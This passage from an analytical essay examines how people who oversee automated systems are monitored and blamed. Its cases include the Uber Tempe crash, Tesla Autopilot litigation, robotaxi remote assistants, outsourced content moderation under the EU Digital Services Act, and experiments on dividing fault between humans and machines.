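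But the division of responsibility looks much less satisfactory if the aim is to prevent another death. The operator could have prevented this one, while Uber could have reduced the risk in every car it tested by keeping the second operator, leaving Volvo's automatic braking on or watching the footage. The NTSB described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. Uber could have foreseen such lapses, and had already caught 18 operators using phones.

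The safety driver's guilt doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility, since both can be fully responsible for different failures. Her light sentence seems defensible, but the absence of any comparable public judgment on the company's decisions is harder to defend. Uber did face some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and had to explain itself to the NTSB. The NTSB's inquiry comes close to what Bovens means by accountability, though the agency could only make recommendations, and federal law bars lawyers from using its report as evidence in a damages suit.

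### When software began to watch

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a new camera system in its cars. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the software sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided what to do. Uber described the system as a coaching tool. The software screened all the driving time, so supervisors no longer had to guess whose footage to watch.

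Going by the NTSB's timings, whether a chime could have prevented the Tempe collision would have depended on how soon it sounded. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, and the car could have stopped in time if she had braked hard by about two seconds before it. A chime two seconds after she looked down would have left her about two seconds to look up and brake. A chime after three seconds would have left about one, and a chime after four would have come too late to avoid hitting Herzberg, although braking could still have reduced the force.

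Earlier warnings might have mattered more than the last one. Seven of her 23 glances in the final three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so with a three-second limit her supervisor would have received several reports before the car reached Herzberg. But if the supervisor hadn't read them until the next morning, only the chimes could have made a difference that night.

The NTSB said the new arrangement "begins to address" the failures in oversight. It's hard to tell how much the camera contributed, because Uber also brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. It also removed the delay before emergency braking and revised the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software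 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Many carmakers now use similar cameras to time how long the driver's head and eyes are turned away from the road. A typical one sits near the steering wheel and lights the driver's face with invisible infrared, so it also works at night. If the driver ignores several warnings, the car may slow down or lock them out of the automated features. The time limit before a warning has to be short enough to leave the driver time to react, but a very short one will produce warnings for ordinary glances at the speedometer.

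### What investigators found about Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps its distance from other cars, but the driver must supervise it constantly. For years, Tesla checked that supervision mainly with a steering-wheel sensor that detected the slight resistance of a driver's hands. Drivers could pass the check with one hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and some people hung weights on the wheel. In 2021, Tesla also began using a camera inside the car to monitor attention.

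The NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of two Autopilot crashes, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and one in Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. After investigating another 2018 crash, in Mountain View, California, it found that steering-wheel sensing was not an effective way to monitor engagement.

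In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, finished a much larger investigation of Tesla. It reviewed 956 reported crashes and analyzed 467 of them more closely. In 211 of those, the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for such a permissive system. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings through a software update. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update was good enough, partly because cars that already had it had crashed.

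These figures show that many drivers looked away for long enough to hit something they should have seen. They don't show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, which would require comparing crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads. Uber's operator was in much the same position as these drivers, except that Uber employed and trained its operator, while Tesla's customers had only bought a car.

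### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The victims' side argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding Autopilot's control of the car's speed by pressing the accelerator.

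In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and set total compensation at about $129 million. Tesla owed $42.6 million of that, divided between Benavides's estate and Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

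Unlike the criminal court in Arizona, the jury could blame the driver for most of the crash and still hold the company responsible for its part. The percentages may look more precise than they are, because there is no obvious way to measure whether a distracted driver is 67% or 60% responsible. But a rough division is probably closer to the truth than a finding that only the driver or only the company did anything wrong.

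Tesla's supporters object most strongly to the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify them, and points out that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The second argument is weaker because punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing a third of the harm. Whether Tesla behaved that badly is a fair question for an appeal.

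Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the appeals court to order judgment for Tesla or a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the three states want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepts that argument, carmakers might worry less about using weaker driver monitoring than the technology allows. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026.

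### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Most robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, but people help them remotely. When the software has low confidence in its next move, it can send a question or a proposed route to a remote assistant, who looks at the car's camera images and replies. Aurora (2026) and six other companies described this work in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. They said the car's software stays in control and can reject unsafe advice. Tesla also lets its assistants drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

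Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Like Amazon's video reviewers, the assistants see only the cases that the software refers to them, so they can't catch mistakes that the software makes with high confidence.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office criticizes all seven companies for refusing to say how often their cars request help. Knowing the frequency would also make it much easier to judge the assistants' working conditions. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, an average of 340 miles for each hour an assistant works. If a car requested help every ten miles, each assistant would receive 34 requests an hour and have plenty of time for them. If it requested help every mile, each assistant would receive a request about every eleven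 seconds. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before anyone answers, so the real workload could be far lower than either figure.

The letters contain more about how companies measure these overseers than is available for Uber's reviewers.

| Company | How it measures remote assistants | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Correctness and handling time, with quality checks on a sample | Immediate loss of certification until retraining |
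| Tesla | Random audits of help requests; software that detects inattention | Removal from active duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in knowledge |
| May Mobility | Screen recordings, a database of interactions and managers who observe live | A simulation for training and a counselling session; dismissal if serious problems persist |
| Motional | Successful completions, and the time to connect and resolve a request | Not stated |
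| Aurora | Measures of efficiency and performance, without details | An investigation of how the error happened, which can lead to changes in the tools |

Zoox and Nuro mention audits and performance monitoring but name no specific measures.

Waymo's two measures resemble Amazon's, and the same questions apply. Waymo doesn't say in its letter what reference answer it uses for correctness, how fast an assistant has to be, or whether a slow answer can count against someone who was right to be careful. Immediate decertification keeps an assistant who has just made an error away from live cars, but it may discourage assistants from reporting errors that nobody else noticed. Aurora's approach seems better in this respect because the company treats the tools as a possible cause of the mistake. However, Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight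 hours and get ten minutes off for every 75 worked.

In January 2026, an assistant's error led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars the month before, after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times. In the January incident, the car stopped for the bus and sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. According to the NTSB, nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

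Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That claim may hold only for some kinds of advice. If an assistant suggests a route with a cyclist in it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. In Austin, the software had requested a fact from the assistant that it could not determine confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

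A quick "No" would also have shortened the assistant's average handling time, without lowering the correctness score unless Waymo checked that request. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would only have kept passengers waiting. A correctness score that counts these mistakes equally gives an assistant too little reason to be cautious about buses.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced legislation on where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delays and what companies must report. Rules on location or delay would probably not have changed the assistant's answer in Austin, because the assistant was in the United States, where Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still. Reporting rules could help more if they required companies to disclose how often assistants give wrong answers and how long they have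 to respond.

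## Content moderation: quotas, audits and outsourced reviewers

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. Like the assistants who respond to requests from robotaxis, they mostly see what software sends them. But there is more public evidence of moderators' errors, because users can appeal when their posts are removed, and European law requires large platforms to publish some of the results.

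### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose Tom writes "you're dead on Saturday" under a photo of a friend whose football team is about to play his. It's a joke, but software may classify it as a threat.

According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook first uses software to limit how fast accounts can post and to compare each post with material it has removed before. An AI also looks for violations that don't match earlier ones. It can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a person. It ranks posts for human review by how severe the violation would be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example of a policy where the AI's assessment can be uncertain, because so much depends on how people know each other. Such posts go to a team with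 the right language and expertise, which can pass them on to specialists.

| Step | What happens to Tom's post | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The AI rates it as a possible threat | The AI checks Tom |
| Routing | The AI removes it or puts it in a moderator's queue | If the AI removes it, nobody checks the AI yet |
| Suggestion | The moderator's screen may highlight words or propose a label | |
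| Decision | The moderator removes the post or keeps it | The moderator checks the AI |
| Measurement | The decision counts towards a daily total, and an auditor may decide the case again | Software and an auditor check the moderator |
| Appeal | Tom asks for another decision | A reviewer checks the AI or the first moderator |

Whether automation or a person removes a post depends heavily on which rule is involved. In the first half of 2025, automation made 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the European Union, but almost 11 million of the total were spam. Automation made 94% of the removals for adult nudity, 15% of those for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. So if Tom's post was removed as a threat, a person probably made the decision.

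### What 13 moderators told Bloomberg

The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* reports interviews with 13 professional moderators, which Bloomberg published in September 2025. All but one said their AI tools made the work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, said that about 80% of the suggestions don't match and that moderators there don't even look at them. "Kevin" (a pseudonym), who screens African TikTok videos for a contractor, estimated that the AI fails up to 70% of the time. It had pointed to a car's fuel gauge when the problem was the speedometer reading of 200 km/h, and had identified a young child as 17.

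These are personal estimates from a small group who agreed to talk to a reporter, and nobody compared them with a log. They don't necessarily contradict the much better figures that platforms publish, because moderators see a selection of difficult posts. Suppose an AI settles 950 of 1,000 posts alone and gets 98% of them right. It sends the other 50 to moderators and suggests the right label for only 30%. The AI is right about 94.6% of all posts, but 70% of the suggestions moderators see are wrong. A bad suggestion also doesn't always mean a wrong decision. An AI that points to the wrong dial might still have removed the right video, though mistaking a child for a 17-year-old could easily matter.

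Kevin corrects the AI's labels in detail, which takes time he would rather spend on urgent posts, and he believes his corrections are training his replacement. If Kadenova's colleagues ignore the tool's suggestions, they are unlikely to suffer from automation bias, but they also get no help from the tool.

Michael Nkoko, who used to moderate for one of Meta's contractors, said the AI took down posts for reasons that made no sense to him. When users appealed, moderators like him had to handle the appeals, but his daily quota of tickets stayed the same.

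Meta replied that mistakes make up a small portion of the content it removes. TikTok said that its use of AI to support moderators was at a very early stage and that new tools had to meet "firm quality benchmarks". It also said that moderators were removing 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos because software now handled more of them. This is a real benefit to moderators. Kevin said the job had left him and his colleagues depressed. Neither company said in its reply what happens to a quota when appeals go up.

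### Quotas and audits

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that moderators review 600 to 800 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that is 36 to 48 seconds per item. Suppose a moderator has to review 700 items, or one every 41 seconds. If a fifth of them are appeals that take 80 seconds each, the other 560 get about 31 seconds each, so appeals against the AI's wrong removals leave less time to catch its other mistakes.

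Facebook (2018) denied having such quotas, writing that none of its roughly 15,000 reviewers had to complete a set number of reports and that their pay did not depend on how much they reviewed. Practice may have changed before Nkoko started work, or his employer may have set a target that Facebook did not ask for.

The audits seem better designed than the quota. According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), auditors checked a sample of reviewers' decisions every week, and other people regularly audited the auditors. Meta said in *Why Claims of Bias in Our Content Review Process Are Wrong* (2023) that it still audited random samples from all review teams weekly, and that it assigned posts to reviewers at random so nobody could choose easy cases or favour one side of a conflict. These audits compare reviewers' decisions with a person's judgement, which avoids the worst problem with scoring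 overseers by their agreement with the AI.

That judgement is still uncertain when the rule is vague. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* acknowledges that two people can decide the same post differently if a policy isn't specific enough, and the company uses audits partly to find such gaps. If an auditor would have removed Tom's joke and the moderator kept it, either of them could be at fault, or the rule could be. A contractor that counts every disagreement as the moderator's error holds the moderator responsible for the platform's unclear drafting.

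A random sample also contains few of the posts that matter most. If one ticket in 200 is a real threat and the auditor checks 50 a week, the audit will include a threat about once a month. A moderator could miss most threats and still have an excellent score. Planting test items in the moderator's queue would help, as it does in airport security.

Scoring does not always have to threaten someone's job. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, new reviewers get at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practise on a copy of the review system. Afterwards they receive a report on which policies they apply accurately and which they need to work on.

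### Better-measured error rates

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the first time. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake by Meta's own standards. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. That is a fair measure of how much the mistakes affect speech overall, but precision is the better guide to whether a particular removal was right.

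Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that wrongful removals briefly more than doubled in late 2025 because of a bug. Scoring individual moderators would not have prevented this increase.

Precision leaves out the harmful posts that stay up. Recall, the share of violating posts that a system catches, is meant to cover them. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected what eight platforms reported about their automated systems in the EU for the second half of 2025. Four of the results look like this:

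| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's 100% accuracy and 52% recall can both be right, because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. At 52% recall, the software removes 520 of them and misses 480. At 96% precision, it also removes about 22 harmless posts. It makes about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

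TikTok's recall may only measure how much of the violating content it found was handled by software. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automation acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, the same figure as TikTok's recall. If TikTok calculated recall this way, a violating post that nobody found wouldn't lower it. YouTube's very low recall could also come from an unusual definition.

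The precision figure is easier to interpret. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in that half-year. If software made 93.8% of those removals and 2.4% of its decisions were wrong, about 2.5 million of its removals were mistakes. TikTok (2025) had claimed 99.2% accuracy for the previous half-year, but the EU's new reporting template came into use in between, so the lower figures don't show that its AI got worse.

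All these numbers depend on people who label samples of posts. Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram content views that were of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta said this apparent increase came from changes to reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta now uses AI to help with this measurement too. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, warns that if the AI, the people who hear appeals and the auditors all misread a policy the same way, the platform's measured precision will be too high and few appeals will succeed.

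### AI and staffing in late 2026

The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation companies over a few years. People would still decide the most critical cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and hands decisions to AI only where it consistently beats the existing methods. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as many violations as people and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

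By the summer of 2026, large language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to raise that share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's reply that, in tests since March, its models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

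If those results hold across the whole platform, replacing a hurried first reviewer with a language model will improve the average decision. But no person will check a post unless a user complains or an auditor happens to pick it. Decisions can also improve on average while still being poor for some users. The digital-rights group EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's older software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but they may not moderate all of them equally well.

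Agarwal and colleagues write that, within a defined area of moderation, automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person to decide. Human moderators, who used to decide cases, now sample the systems' decisions and estimate their quality. This can improve far more decisions than reviewing posts one by one, but it usually happens too late to help a user whose post was wrongly judged.

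Meta has also cut its own staff. The 8,000 job cuts announced in May 2026 included members of its integrity teams, who work against disinformation, incitement and harassment, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta had considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. Sorting posts is a narrower task than most office jobs, so this setback may be weak evidence about AI's ability to moderate content.

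TikTok had 5,807 moderators in the EU in December 2024, down from 6,354 in its previous report, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, describes later layoffs affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as TikTok and Meta turn to AI and move part of the work elsewhere. A falling headcount in Europe can therefore mean that people in another country are doing the job, perhaps for a different contractor and with different targets.

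### Two mistakes at a contractor

In 2022 Meta said that its partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites. In such an arrangement, the platform writes the rules and chooses the AI, the contractor hires the reviewers and manages their daily targets, and the reviewers make the decisions that go on record.

In a hypothetical case, a post urges people to drive a minority out of a town, using a word that became a slur last month. The AI doesn't recognise the word and leaves the post up. A user reports it, but few people have shared it, so it goes near the bottom of the queue. The moderator who eventually opens it has 31 seconds to review it and speaks a different dialect. She leaves the post up, and a few days later a crowd attacks a shop.

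Each party can give an explanation that may be true. The platform can say that its rules forbid incitement and the moderator failed to apply them. The contractor can say that her audited accuracy was above target and that the platform never sent an updated list of slurs. The moderator can say that she had half a minute to decide. But the platform and the contractor have far more power than she does to prevent the next mistake. The platform could update the list, or move possible incitement up the queue and give moderators more time to review it. The contractor could hire someone who speaks the dialect.

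Moderators also help an AI learn new slurs. "Peter", a Nigerian moderator who spoke to Bloomberg, reports slurs that the AI missed, and his company's system eventually began to recognise some of them. If reporting a new word takes two minutes and doesn't count as a ticket, a strict quota makes such reports less likely.

Now suppose the AI removes Tom's joke without asking anyone. If he doesn't appeal, the contractor's audits won't catch the mistake, because they sample moderators' decisions, and no moderator made this one. If he does appeal, a moderator restores the post and spends 80 seconds of her quota correcting the AI's error. If the AI had instead suggested "threat" and a moderator had confirmed it, the decision would be recorded as hers, and an audit could count the error against her. The company that chose the AI would look better in the second case, although the AI made the same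 mistake in both.

The platform can't plausibly claim that a contractor's targets are outside its control. Facebook's *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) says that the company's contracts explicitly require good facilities, wellness breaks and psychological support, and that it holds weekly calls and monthly and quarterly reviews with its partners. A company that can require breaks can also limit quotas, or at least ask what they are. EFF recommends that platforms regularly audit their vendors. To be useful here, an audit would have to cover how much time moderators get as well as how accurate they are.

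Outsourcing also makes it harder for moderators to find out who is accountable to them. Telus, a Canadian company that moderated for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of Meta's contract. In September 2026 a minority union asked a Barcelona court to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of those affected had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. The larger unions had agreed to the layoff package, so even workers' representatives disagree about the retaliation claim. The union sued both Telus and Meta, so Meta must also respond to the claim.

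People who label data for AI companies face a similar problem. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) says that contracting in developing countries has let technology companies deny responsibility for poor conditions, which allegedly include punishing performance targets. It also reports that Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

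Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, about a moderation decision. Tom could complain that his joke was removed, and the person who reported the slur could complain that the post stayed up. The platform must have appropriately qualified staff supervise its decisions on these complaints and may not make them solely by automated means. Supervision is a looser requirement than having a person decide each complaint, so a platform might argue that it complies if an AI drafts the answers and staff approve them in bulk. Their review could then become as symbolic as that of Uber's reviewers in Kraków.

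Appeals correct many mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures for the law's first two years, in which users contested about 165 million decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which handled more than 1,800 in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed in which a platform had kept reported hate speech online. As with the appeals against insurance denials, these percentages cover only contested decisions, so none of them is an error rate for moderation as a whole.

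Successful appeals can still put a limit on a platform's claims, as Agarwal and colleagues explain. If a platform removes *D* posts and later reverses *R* of those removals, at least *R* removals were wrong, apart from a share *ε* of reversals that were themselves mistakes or favours. So

precision ≤ 1 − (1 − *ε*)*R*/*D*

This holds no matter how few people appeal, because unreported mistakes can only lower the true precision. In one of their examples, a platform aims for 97% precision, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified.

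The method is very sensitive to which posts each number includes. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. That seems to cap its precision at about 95.2%, which doesn't necessarily contradict the 97.6% it reported in Europe, because the two percentages cover different removals. The European figure covers only automated decisions in one region, and some of the videos reinstated worldwide may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

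The DSA also requires platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The breakdown could show whether moderation is worse in smaller languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages in the first reports on the new template. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no figures.

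It can be hard to tell whether a person took part in a moderation decision at all. Platforms must send an EU database a statement of reasons for each moderation action, disclosing any use of automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but classified no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its actions as non-automated, although it took many of them almost instantly.

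The DSA requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each EU language, along with their qualifications, training and support, so outsiders can see when a team shrinks. But the accuracy indicators cover only automated systems, and the DSA doesn't require platforms to publish their contractors' quotas, the time allowed per post or how often moderators overrule the AI.

The DSA also doesn't define accuracy or make platforms commit to a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions not overturned on appeal. It could then improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. A contractor could have the same effect, without instruction from the platform, by scoring appeal reviewers on how often they agree with the original decision.

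## How blame is assigned after a failure

Appeals and audits can establish that a decision was wrong without settling whose fault it was. A finding against a particular person takes longer because somebody has to notice the failure, pull the records, name a cause and decide on a sanction. A monitoring system affects each of these steps, usually to the overseer's disadvantage, as the invented depot fire illustrates.

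### From the fire to the dismissal

A burning parcel is obvious, but most failures are less visible, and which ones a company notices depends on what its software measures. The depot's scoring program flags Dana when her average rises above six seconds or her agreement score falls. Nothing flags a manager who sets a pace at which checkers miss more than half of the wrong labels. By the day of the fire, Dana's file may already include a slow week in March and a cluster of overrides. An investigator who reads that file first will probably think worse of her, even if none of the entries relates to batteries.

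The next step is to collect records, which are rarely balanced. *Accountability Capture* distinguishes records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, test data and training manuals. Software can produce the first kind automatically, but someone usually has to write the second. For the day of the fire, the depot could have 4,200 time-stamped entries on Dana and one old email about the six-second target. Similarly, the Tempe investigators could count the operator's downward glances, but nobody could say how many spot-checks Uber had made of its operators.

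The imbalance can be avoided. Uber's car also logged how its software classified the pedestrian, so the NTSB could explain the software's part in the crash. In the naviHealth case, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated and disciplined its staff. But getting these records took a federal agency and a court, while a supervisor at the depot can open Dana's log in a minute.

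An investigator can usually choose among several causes of a failure, and people tend to pick the one that involved breaking a rule. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* describes an experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and later the receptionist has no pen to take a message. Only the assistants had permission to take pens. On average, participants said that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not.

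Dana is in the same position as the professor. Most employers that set a time target also require staff to check carefully. After a fire, a four-second check looks like a breach of that requirement, while the manager who set the six-second target broke no rule.

The invented catch rate from the depot, 1 − e^(−*t*/10) after *t* seconds, gives an idea of how misleading this can be. Dana misses 67% of wrong labels if she looks for four seconds, 55% if she looks for six and 27% if she looks for thirteen. Assume that a longer look never loses an error that a shorter one would catch. Then, of every 100 errors she misses at four seconds:

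- she would have caught about 18 by taking the full six seconds;
- she would have caught another 41 if the company had allowed thirteen;
- she would have missed the remaining 41 anyway.

The log draws attention to the two seconds she didn't use, but it doesn't show the seven extra seconds the company could have given her, which matter more than twice as much.

An investigator should also look at the decisions that went well. If Dana spends four seconds or less on a third of all parcels, about a third of her failures will follow a quick look even if speed makes no difference. To find out whether speed matters, the investigator would have to compare her failures with the errors she caught.

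A company can sanction an overseer more easily than an overseer can sanction a company. The depot can end Dana's contract this week, while the burned worker's lawsuit may take years. Dismissing her also gives the company a result to report, but the inquiry loses the person who could best explain why checkers hurry.

Automatic warnings shorten the process further. When Amazon's software issues a write-up for time off task, it detects the pause, records it, classifies it as a failing and starts the sanction. A manager may hear the worker's reasons only afterwards, as happened with Isaac, the stower who had gone to get medication.

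### How record-keeping changes the work

An investigator might still treat the log as a neutral account of what Dana did. *Accountability Capture* gives a reason for caution. It builds on work from 1993 by Philip Agre, who used the word "capture" for reorganising human activity so that computers can track it. Agre divided the process into five phases, which at the depot might go like this:

1. **Analysis:** the company breaks checking down into units, such as a photograph, a look and a key press.
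2. **Articulation:** it defines how the units fit together. A check starts when the photograph appears and ends when Dana presses a key.
3. **Imposition:** it makes people work that way. Dana stays at her screen instead of walking over to the belt.
4. **Instrumentation:** it installs the software that collects the data, and people begin to adapt to being recorded.
5. **Elaboration:** it stores and audits the records, combines them with others and uses them for new purposes, such as ranking staff.

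Agre was interested in how organisations gain from this. Accountability capture is the same process when records are kept so that someone can answer for a system. A regulator might ask the depot to prove that a person reviews every label. The depot would then log every key press, and the regulator would accept the log whether or not Dana looked at the photograph. Anything useful she does without pressing a key, such as asking a colleague about an odd shape, goes unrecorded and may eventually stop being part of her job.

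People adapt to having their attendance recorded. When employers required office workers to come in, some began "coffee badging", which means tapping their card at the entrance, staying briefly and leaving. The badge data were still accurate, but for these workers a tap no longer meant a day's attendance. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

The paper also reports a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 31% said it kept them to comply with laws and regulations. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changing the data back after the audit.

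Record-keeping also had benefits. Of the 58 respondents who said it had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and some had seen colleagues become more careful. The percentages are a rough guide, because the respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience. The survey also didn't measure how often employers used such records to blame someone. But if even a few colleagues adjust their figures, an honest checker will look worse in the log than an evasive one, and this is hard to correct for after an accident.

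### Experiments on who gets the blame

Even with records of a failure, people have to decide who is at fault. Several experiments have tested how they divide blame between a person and a machine.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In each case, a main driver controlled the car and a second driver could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether person or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

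So people don't simply side with machines. The reduction appears in missed interventions, where the main driver makes an error and the second driver fails to correct it. Oversight usually fails this way, as it did when the depot's AI mislabelled the parcel and Dana didn't catch it.

Avery tested a related situation, in which a machine hands control to a person and an accident follows. In the first study, 30 American adults eligible for jury service read sixteen short crash reports. In every report, the car's AI told the driver to take over before the crash. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the conditions were and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0, definitely the human driver, to 100, definitely the AI.

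The average was 12.5, and no single report averaged more than 28. Avery then asked other groups of 30 to choose between the driver and the AI's developers, or between the driver and the company that created the AI. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so naming the people behind the AI made very little difference.

In some of these reports, the driver had been driving for half an hour or more, so blaming them was reasonable. Blaming the driver is harder to justify where the AI handed over control shortly before the crash, in difficult conditions, to someone who was out of practice.

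Another 35 participants each read one report and answered separate questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability. Their answers to the different questions were statistically indistinguishable. Philosophers and lawyers keep these ideas apart for good reasons, but a juror who concludes that Dana's key press helped to cause the fire may slide into thinking that she should pay for it. (A sample this small could easily miss modest differences.)

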